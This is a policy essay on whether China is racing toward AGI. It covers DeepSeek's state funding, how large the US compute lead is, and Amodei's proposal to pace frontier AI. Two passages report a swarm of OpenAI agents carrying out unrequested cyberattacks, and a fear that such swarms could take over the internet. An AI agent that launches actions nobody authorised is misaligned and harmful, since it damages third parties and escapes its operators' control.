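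Officials have also become more willing to discuss very powerful AI. The internet regulator's 2025 safety framework describes sudden leaps in intelligence after which AI might compete with humanity for control, according to Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us*. In November 2026 an article in *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, warned that an "intelligence explosion" could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan considers this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese outlet, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). These statements make it harder to argue that nobody near the leadership has thought about AGI. But people can worry about a technology without wanting to build it first, and the *Qiushi* article didn't call for slowing down either.

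The signals about competition with the United States are mixed. ChinaTalk's sceptic quotes Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, who leads the Party's science and technology commission, promising that China would not engage in "unrestrained international competition". Mint reports that in September 2026 Chen Yixin, the state security minister, presented AI as the main battleground of the rivalry with America. Ding probably has more influence than Chen over research budgets. Mint adds that those who build and regulate China's leading models won't slow down while America improves its own, though that alone doesn't mean they are racing.

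A 2026 reply in The Wire China argues that people mistake Beijing's focus on deployment for a lack of interest in AGI, and connects that mistake with the surprise at Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2. The surprise was justified, but the models are evidence about their developers, Moonshot and Z.ai, and don't show what the government wanted.

The sceptic's argument about money has weakened the most. In early 2025 none of the major Chinese startups except perhaps DeepSeek was worth more than $3.3 billion, about a ninetieth of OpenAI's valuation. *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？* (郑, 2026) reports that DeepSeek's second funding round, in autumn 2026, valued it at 615.5 billion yuan, or about $91 billion. That is still only around a tenth of the valuation of OpenAI or Anthropic, each of which was approaching a trillion dollars in June. DeepSeek also had fewer staff, about a twentieth of Anthropic's number at the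 end of 2025, according to Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*.

### State money in DeepSeek

Someone who believes China is racing towards AGI could now point to state investment in DeepSeek, which in early 2025 depended entirely on its parent hedge fund for money. The National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund put about $150 million into DeepSeek's first outside funding round, which closed in June 2026. Mint's *DeepSeek becomes China’s most valuable AI startup after over $7.4 billion fundraise* reports that the fund had planned to invest much more and at one point to lead the round. This is probably the $8.2 billion state AI fund that RAND describes. If so, it put less than 2 per cent of its money into the Chinese laboratory best known for pursuing AGI. But according to The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time*, it was the only outside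 investor to invest directly and keep its voting rights.

State-backed investors supplied 2 per cent of DeepSeek's first funding round and 27 per cent of its second, according to figures in 聯合新聞網's *DeepSeek第二輪千億融資細節曝光！騰訊寧王領跑 吸引30家投資人入場*. The second round raised 105.5 billion yuan, so they contributed about 28.5 billion yuan ($4.2 billion), some 29 times as much as in the first round in June. China Mobile and CITIC Securities put in 8 billion yuan each. On the amounts alone, this is the strongest new evidence that the state is backing a laboratory that aims to build AGI.

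The terms of the investment, however, appear to give state investors little control over DeepSeek. They invested through a partnership that holds 17.3 per cent of the company, and 郑 reports that the partnership's investors have no votes. If state-backed investors own 27 per cent of the partnership, they hold less than 5 per cent of DeepSeek through it. 世界新聞網's *DeepSeek2輪融資新增31股東 新估值超6000億 再刷新中國AI業紀錄* reports that some state investors stayed out because of this structure and that investors could hardly negotiate the terms. A government that wanted to direct DeepSeek's research would probably have insisted on more control. China Mobile and China Telecom also have commercial reasons to invest, as most of the industrial investors hoped to use the technology or do business with DeepSeek.

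The Party can also influence a company by stopping its engineers from travelling and, if the October proposal becomes law, by refusing to license the export of a model. The investors may also have obtained unpublished promises, which DeepSeek has no routine duty to disclose. AsiaOne's *Chinese filing implies DeepSeek valuation of around $67b* describes a rare piece of public evidence on the price of the first round, a filing by a luggage maker that had to tell its own shareholders about a tiny indirect stake.

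ChinaTalk's conclusion therefore still holds for the central government, though the evidence for it is weaker than in 2025. Diffusion still better describes Beijing's priorities, but the state's growing stake in DeepSeek has made the Jamestown view more plausible. The chip-shortage explanation may be right about some companies, but Beijing's treatment of the H200 is evidence against applying it to the state.

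### What silence proves

Whether China has a hidden programme is harder to judge, because people who believe it does can say they would expect to find no evidence. How much the lack of evidence counts against such a programme depends on how well China could hide it. The following numbers are invented to show the reasoning and are not estimates of the real chances.

Suppose that, before looking, an analyst gives a hidden programme a 20 per cent chance. Such a programme would stay invisible half the time. A country without one would look clean 95 per cent of the time, and in the other 5 per cent something innocent, such as a large data centre for video, would raise a false alarm. Out of 100 such countries, 20 have a programme and 10 of those show nothing. Of the 80 without one, 76 show nothing. If the analyst sees nothing, the chance of a programme is

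10 / (10 + 76) = 0.116, or about 12 per cent.

Now suppose a programme would stay invisible 90 per cent of the time. Then 18 of the 20 cases with a programme would show nothing, and the chance that a programme exists would be 18 / (18 + 76), or about 19 per cent, so even a careful search would barely lower the analyst's initial estimate of 20 per cent. If a country with a programme were exactly as likely to look clean as one without, the estimate would stay at 20 per cent.

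In the same example, the strength of a suspicious sign as evidence depends on how often programmes stay hidden. If they stay hidden half the time, 10 of them show a sign, along with 4 innocent countries, so the chance that a country showing a sign has a programme rises to 71 per cent. If they stay hidden 90 per cent of the time, only 2 show a sign, and the chance rises to 33 per cent. An analyst who believes that China can hide almost anything should therefore give less weight to an apparent discovery, since it is more likely to be a false alarm.

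Searching again next year may not help, because satellites that missed a site this year will probably miss it again for the same reason. If the two searches were independent, finding nothing again would lower the chance that a hidden site exists from 12 to about 6 per cent in the easier case. If they aren't, the chance may hardly change.

"A hidden AGI programme" could mean a secret copy of Colossus 2, or a few dozen researchers with some thousands of chips at a military institute. Which numbers are realistic depends heavily on the programme's size. A smelter might explain a large site's high power use, but it would be harder to explain the cooling equipment, which is mainly what Epoch AI used to measure Horinger, though Epoch knew where to look. The lack of reports is therefore fairly good evidence against a secret Colossus 2, but very weak evidence against the small military programme.

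### Signs that would change the judgement

ChinaTalk wrote in 2025 that it would reconsider its view if the government or major investors began radically centralising resources while changing their public tone. The table makes these conditions more specific.

| Sign | Has it appeared by early December 2026? |
|---|---|
| The state concentrates advanced chips in one laboratory | No public evidence |
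| Beijing lets in Nvidia's better chips and directs them to such a laboratory | No |
| Leading laboratories stop publishing weights | Not generally, though Alibaba has kept its best model closed |
| A large budget is set aside for AGI | No |
| State investors take control of a leading laboratory | Partly: they have put much more money into DeepSeek, mostly without votes |
| A national plan sets a date or a required ability for AGI | Partly: the Five-Year Plan names AGI but sets neither |
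| Leading researchers stop publishing and appearing in public | No clear sign, and travel curbs make one harder to notice |

Closed weights need the most careful interpretation, because laboratories can have several innocent reasons for keeping them private. When Alibaba first withheld the weights of its best model in 2026, some observers wondered whether Beijing was behind it. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai kept publishing theirs, which suggested that Alibaba had made a business decision, according to Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?*. A more telling sign would be several laboratories closing their models at about the same time without an obvious commercial reason.

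Beijing is preparing ways to restrict foreign access to Chinese AI. *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the commerce ministry's meetings with AI companies also covered tougher penalties for stealing AI technology, and that worry about American models such as Mythos added to the pressure. This is one of the few reported cases of Beijing reacting to a particular American model, but the measures would protect Chinese technology rather than speed up its development. Li (2026), in *US-China AI rivalry, part 2*, says Beijing might also control training data and chip designs. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, reads the later proposal for export licences as a warning that Beijing can shut off the supply, not a decision to do so. Webster noted in August that Xi had called for both openness and control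 in the same speech, and thought the government had not yet decided how to balance them.

The American rule on rented chips may force Beijing into a choice that shows its priorities more clearly, because DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai have the fewest alternatives. Beijing could leave them to compete for Huawei's chips, as it seems to have done until now. If it instead took chips from the large internet companies, whose products bring AI to hundreds of millions of users, and gave them to a laboratory that works on AGI, it would be putting AGI ahead of diffusion. It would then be much harder to argue that China is not racing towards AGI.

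## How uncertainty about China shapes American choices

A Foreign Policy article, summarised in Russian by Minval Politika, compares American fears about Chinese AI with a Cold War forecast of Soviet missile numbers. In 1957 the US Air Force studied what Soviet factories could produce and forecast that the Soviet Union would have 500 intercontinental missiles by 1960, several hundred more than the United States planned to deploy. Washington sped up its own missile programme. The forecast was wrong, according to the article, but Moscow still had to take the extra American missiles into account.

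A mistaken estimate of a rival can keep a race going, because the rival's response may look like proof that the estimate was right.

US intelligence agencies concluded in their 2025 threat assessment, quoted by Just Security, that China "almost certainly" has a national strategy to displace the United States as the world's most influential AI power by 2030. This is compatible with Chan's view that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for AGI, because China could gain influence by spreading AI through its factories and selling it abroad. An American official who reads the assessment as a warning that China wants to reach AGI first is adding the claim about AGI.

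In autumn 2026 this uncertainty became central to a practical question, whether American companies could afford to slow down.

### Amodei's limit on a slowdown

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies should improve their models more slowly. He was convinced because AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for, in an incident involving the company Hugging Face. Amodei wants companies to take enough time to make each model safe, with outside evaluators working inside the companies to check, but he doesn't want them to stop training models. He thinks that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the danger.

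"Pacing within democracies will be limited by the lead that US companies have," the Anthropic co-founder writes in a passage quoted by Qian. If American companies slow down by more than that lead allows, he expects projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party to pull ahead. He therefore also wants to restrict China's access to chips and chipmaking equipment, protect models better against theft and act against unauthorised distillation, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

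In May, Anthropic's *2028* (2026) had already made the case for a larger American lead, arguing that tighter export controls and a crackdown on distillation could secure one of 12 to 24 months. Anthropic reasons that when competitors are close, companies skip safety tests and governments hesitate to regulate. It also expects China to be more willing to cooperate on safety if the United States is well ahead. Finally, it fears what Beijing would do with a lead of its own. It argues that if a Chinese company had been the first to build a model like Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which can find and combine software flaws, the Party could have used it against American infrastructure before anyone there could repair the flaws.

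Anthropic would gain commercially from some of these measures, because its competitors use its models to build cheaper ones. But readers can test the argument without settling Anthropic's motive, because much of it depends on the size of the lead. Amodei wants a year or two for safety work. That is as long as the lead Anthropic hopes to secure, and at least about twice the lead most tests show.

### From sixteen times the compute to 13 months

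The top American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese rent abroad. Based on how capabilities have grown with compute in the past, the Institute for Progress (IFP) calculates that this advantage alone should produce a lead of about 13 months. It estimates that distillation lets the Chinese laboratories recover 6.5 of those months. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* gives the fullest account of these estimates.

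Sixteen times as much compute is four doublings, so each doubling corresponds to 13 / 4 = 3.25 months. Distillation therefore has the same effect as two doublings, or four times as many chips. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* describes IFP's result the same way.

The remaining 6.5 months are close to the lag that outside testers find. That is mildly reassuring, but smaller effects of both compute and distillation could leave the same remainder. IFP had little evidence on distillation, mainly experiments such as those DeepSeek published with R1.

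Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington thinks that a gap of three to six months would almost double without distillation, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. ChinaTalk suspects that following the Americans is worth more than 6.5 months, because a follower can also wait for specialised training data to get cheaper, read about methods that have worked, or steal secrets. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* is more doubtful, judging that the distillation Anthropic reported at three Chinese companies had very mixed effects. It adds that nobody knows how much other use of American models went untracked.

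The American companies are now testing the estimate in practice. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its new defences have cut the data distillers harvest by 90 to 99 per cent. If the defences hold and IFP is right, Chinese models should fall further behind over the next year. But ChinaTalk describes several ways round them. Resellers in China offer access to Claude through foreign intermediaries, and when Claude writes software, much of what it does remains visible even if its reasoning is hidden.

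### How long a lead would last

If American companies stopped improving their models while Chinese companies continued at their usual speed, a three-month lead would be gone after three months. If the Americans went at half speed instead, the lead would last six months, but each month would delay their progress by only half a month, so the total delay would still be three months.

The calculation changes if China slows down too. If *L* is the lead in months, and *a* and *c* are the American and Chinese speeds as fractions of normal, the delay gained before China draws level is

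L × (1 − a) / (c − a)

For example, if the Americans go at half speed and the Chinese at three-quarters speed, a 6.5-month lead lasts 26 months and allows 13 months of delay (6.5 × 0.5 / 0.25 = 13). The three-quarters figure is only an illustration.

| True lead | Delay gained if China keeps its speed | Delay gained if the US goes at half speed and China at three-quarters | US lead after a six-month pause, with China at full speed |
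|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 months | 6 months | China ahead by 3 months |
| 6.5 months | 6.5 months | 13 months | half a month |
| 13 months | 13 months | 26 months | 7 months |

If China keeps its speed, only the 13-month lead allows the year or two that Amodei wants. If China slows by a quarter, a lead of 6.5 months is enough. These figures assume that the United States would use up its whole lead. If it kept three months in reserve, a pause could last ten months, three and a half months, or less than a day, depending on the size of the lead.

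China's likely response matters as much as the size of the American lead, and ChinaTalk gives reasons to expect Chinese progress to slow. If American laboratories held back each new model for another six months, Chinese developers would have to wait six months longer to learn from it. Restrictions on American compute would also shorten the lead less than they seem to. By IFP's rule, halving that compute would reduce the lead by 3.25 months in the long run. ChinaTalk concludes that limits on compute or on automated research would use up part of the lead but probably not all of it.

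Catching up is also easier than pulling ahead. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* reports that ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, banned his AI division from distilling other companies' models. The Chinese outlet LatePost paraphrased him as saying that distillation could keep narrowing the gap but that it would be difficult to overtake anyone that way. According to another report, the motive was to avoid trouble with the White House. If Zhang is right, Chinese companies that caught up during an American pause would then have to make further progress on their own, with a sixteenth of the compute.

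The third column of the table's bottom row is probably too generous. IFP's 13-month figure is the lead the United States would have without distillation. But if Chinese companies no longer learned from American models, an American slowdown would do less to slow them.

scaling01 also calls the usual lag figures backward-looking, whereas how long American developers could pause depends on how long Chinese developers would need to reach today's American level. Nobody has observed how long that would take during an American pause. ChinaTalk adds about two months to the published lag to account for models that American laboratories have built but not released.

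### Qian's objection

In December 2026 Qian replied that a bigger lead would not settle the matter. People in Washington had said that stricter controls would put the United States further ahead and make it more comfortable with slowing down, but none of them had a clear answer when asked how far ahead was far enough. Anthropic does give a figure, 12 to 24 months, but Amodei's essay recommends keeping the lead "as large as possible", which sets no point at which the lead is large enough.

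Qian thinks the demand for a larger lead persists because Americans keep finding new Chinese advantages to worry about. When tests show that Chinese models are behind, someone replies that China has more electricity or more engineers. Qian sees three mistakes in these replies: treating ambitions as achievements, resources as useful capabilities, and single examples as representative.

China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and power can't train a model without chips. Only about 1.1 per cent of web content is in Chinese, and platforms such as WeChat block outside crawlers, so Chinese and American companies train on much the same internet data. Raw text also matters less than it did. SemiAnalysis estimates that the first stage of training, which uses most of the text, will take only 7 per cent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's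 combined compute by late 2026, compared with 67 per cent in early 2024. A few famous researchers have returned to China, but most of the researchers Sheehan and Zhuang tracked stayed in the United States, and Qian puts pay at Chinese laboratories at roughly an eighth of the American level.

David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, illustrates what Qian describes. In 2025 he put the American lead at three to six months, according to Fox Business' *China closes gap in AI model development*. In a remark quoted by 80,000 Hours, he put it at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts". After Kimi K3 came out, he again argued that the United States couldn't afford to slow AI down with excessive regulation, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. His conclusion hardly seems to depend on the size of the lead. He also pushed to loosen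 restrictions on Nvidia's sales abroad, although more chips are the surest way for China to narrow the gap.

A good objection to Qian is that tests cover only released models and the skills somebody has thought to test, so China could be more advanced than its scores suggest. American laboratories probably hold back more from release than Chinese ones do, but a secret military project would not appear in the rankings.

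A lead can shrink quickly, so even someone who knows its size today might want a margin of safety. IFP's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) examined a proposal to let Nvidia sell China the B30A, which has half the performance of Nvidia's best chip and costs about half as much. IFP calculated that in 2026 the United States would obtain 31 times as much new compute as China if no American chips reached China, about 12 times as much if smugglers got 4 per cent of the chips through, and less than 4 times as much if Washington allowed B30A sales.

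At 3.25 months per doubling, those ratios correspond to leads of about 16, 11.5 and 6.5 months, or about 9.5, 5 and 0 months after subtracting 6.5 months for distillation. Because the ratios count only one year's new chips, the lead would shrink over several years rather than at once. Still, one licensing decision could eventually reduce the American lead by more than a six-month pause would, and theft of the best American model's weights could do so overnight.

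Qian's points about electricity and researchers also apply best to a short slowdown. China could do little with its spare power in six months, but over three or four years it might build enough chips to use it. The danger that a lead may shrink is therefore a reason to keep a slowdown short or review it often, but it doesn't justify waiting for a lead that nobody has defined. American officials could answer Qian by stating in advance which measurement they will use and how large a lead on it they would need to accept a slowdown of a given length.

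### The costs of being wrong

An official who believes the lead is three months when it is 13 will reject a six-month pause that would have left the United States seven months ahead. Companies then lose six months they could have used to make their models safer. Amodei fears that within six to 12 months a swarm of agents like the one in the OpenAI incident could take over the whole internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. If he is right, those six months could be very valuable.

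The opposite mistake is to believe the American lead is 13 months when it is three. The pause then ends with China three months ahead. Noahpinion's *America is still beating China in the AI race* describes a scenario in which China has a big lead in hacking and could break into American banks and wipe out people's savings. The United States could not hack back, because China would also be using its better models for defense, and it would be very unlikely to start a nuclear war over bank accounts.

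That example requires a large lead, whereas the mistaken pause produces a three-month lead. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but finds that Amodei asserts the dangers of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates them. Bauschard asks how a marginal advantage in models would become military domination when factories, energy and alliances also matter, and how China would react if the United States got the overwhelming advantage Amodei wants. Noahpinion's example suggests an answer to the second question, because a Chinese planner could tell the same story about American hackers and Chinese banks.

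The two mistakes also differ in how soon they would be noticed. If Americans underestimated China's public laboratories, they would find out as soon as one of them released a surprisingly good model, which testers would examine within weeks. American companies could then speed up again, with many more chips than their competitors. Overestimating China is harder to discover, because if nobody slows down, nobody learns whether China would have slowed down too. This favours trying a short slowdown with frequent reviews, unless AI has started to improve itself so fast that a country can't make up even a few lost months.

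### How the contest looks from Beijing

Amodei's proposal combines a slowdown with measures to keep China behind, and Chinese commentators noticed those measures. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes Global Times, a Party-run newspaper, which called Amodei's essay an attempt to preserve Washington's "monopolistic hegemony in cutting-edge technology" and shut China out of global AI governance. The reaction is understandable, because a slowdown that lasts only while the United States stays ahead offers China nothing better than second place.

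Chinese officials have responded in similar terms to American complaints about distillation. Reuters reports in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (The Straits Times) that US Commerce Department officials raised the subject with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July 2026. The Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique. It was open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no concrete commitments, according to an American official. China has since promised "countermeasures" if Washington uses the accusations to "contain" Chinese developers, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026).

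Some of the American evidence supports using the word "contain" to describe an American aim. The Chinese scholar Xiao argues in *US-China AI race must strike a balance between security and openness* that slowing competitors has become almost as important to Washington as staying ahead. Amodei and Anthropic say openly that they want to limit China's compute, which they see as a way to gain time for safety. Chinese officials can see the restrictions but can't verify the motive.

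### What export controls have changed

It is clearer that export controls have changed how Chinese companies work than that they have changed what those companies want. In 2025 four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases that each held 15 hard drives of training data, because sending the data over the internet could have taken months. They planned to train a model on about 300 rented servers and fly home with it. According to 80,000 Hours, Chinese companies bought over a million Nvidia graphics cards in 2026 that are normally used for games and design and fall just below the export limits.

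The chip shortage also helps to explain why Chinese developers publish their models. Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them* pointed out in 2025 that a company without enough chips to serve its users can publish its model and let others run it. That year Moonshot admitted that its Kimi K2 was very slow. If the shortage is the reason, open weights are weaker evidence of Beijing's attitude to AGI than they seem.

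Distillation is another response to the shortage. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents, and found that distillation had spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use. The documents can't show how much of this the controls caused, because distillation also saves money for companies with plenty of chips. But a former ByteDance researcher told AI Under Heaven that a lack of chips and good data had led some laboratories to distil Claude rather than build their own infrastructure.

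The controls work better where governments enforce them. When the United States threatened to restrict chip shipments to Malaysia, the Malaysian government began to require export permits, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80 per cent. Some of that trade may have moved to other countries. The newer curbs on rented chips and distillation also seem to be having an effect. Tom's Hardware reports that DeepSeek is adapting its software to Huawei's chips.

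Anthropic points out that Beijing's main chip programmes began years before the controls, so the controls explain at most part of China's effort to make its own chips. They probably made self-reliance more urgent, and in 2025 Chinese regulators even banned purchases of some Nvidia chips that Washington allowed. Yet 80,000 Hours estimates that American chips will still supply about two-thirds of Chinese AI compute at the end of 2027.

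American products may have changed Chinese behaviour more than American rules have. A source told AI Under Heaven that without ChatGPT, DeepSeek would probably be working on self-driving cars now. The company had also considered nuclear fusion and air taxis, but Liang Wenfeng decided that language models were a good bet because of ChatGPT. This is one person's account of one company, but it shows how an American advance can lead a Chinese company to compete without any order from Beijing.

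### The effects of race talk

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in 2018 that talk of an AI race can do harm even if nobody is racing, because it encourages mistrust, makes cooperation harder and can help start the race it describes. They describe how such talk could have these effects, but their argument is difficult to test because people also talk more about a race when competition really is increasing.

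Some of what they feared has appeared in the dispute over pacing. Trump answered the call for a slowdown by saying that whoever wins AI wins. On that view, any delay is a step towards defeat. Even Anthropic, which wants a larger American lead, objects to the word "race" because it suggests a finish line after which one side has won for good. If there is no finish line, a lead of a few months at any one moment matters less, and it becomes easier to ask what the United States could do with the time.

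But talk of a race has not ruled out restraint. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind both supported Amodei's proposal, although their companies compete with Anthropic and each other. The American and Chinese governments have also found something to agree on. When Xi visited Washington in September 2026, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, as Amodei notes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). If a swarm of AI agents attacked Chinese companies by accident, Beijing could, before deciding how to respond, ask Washington what had happened.
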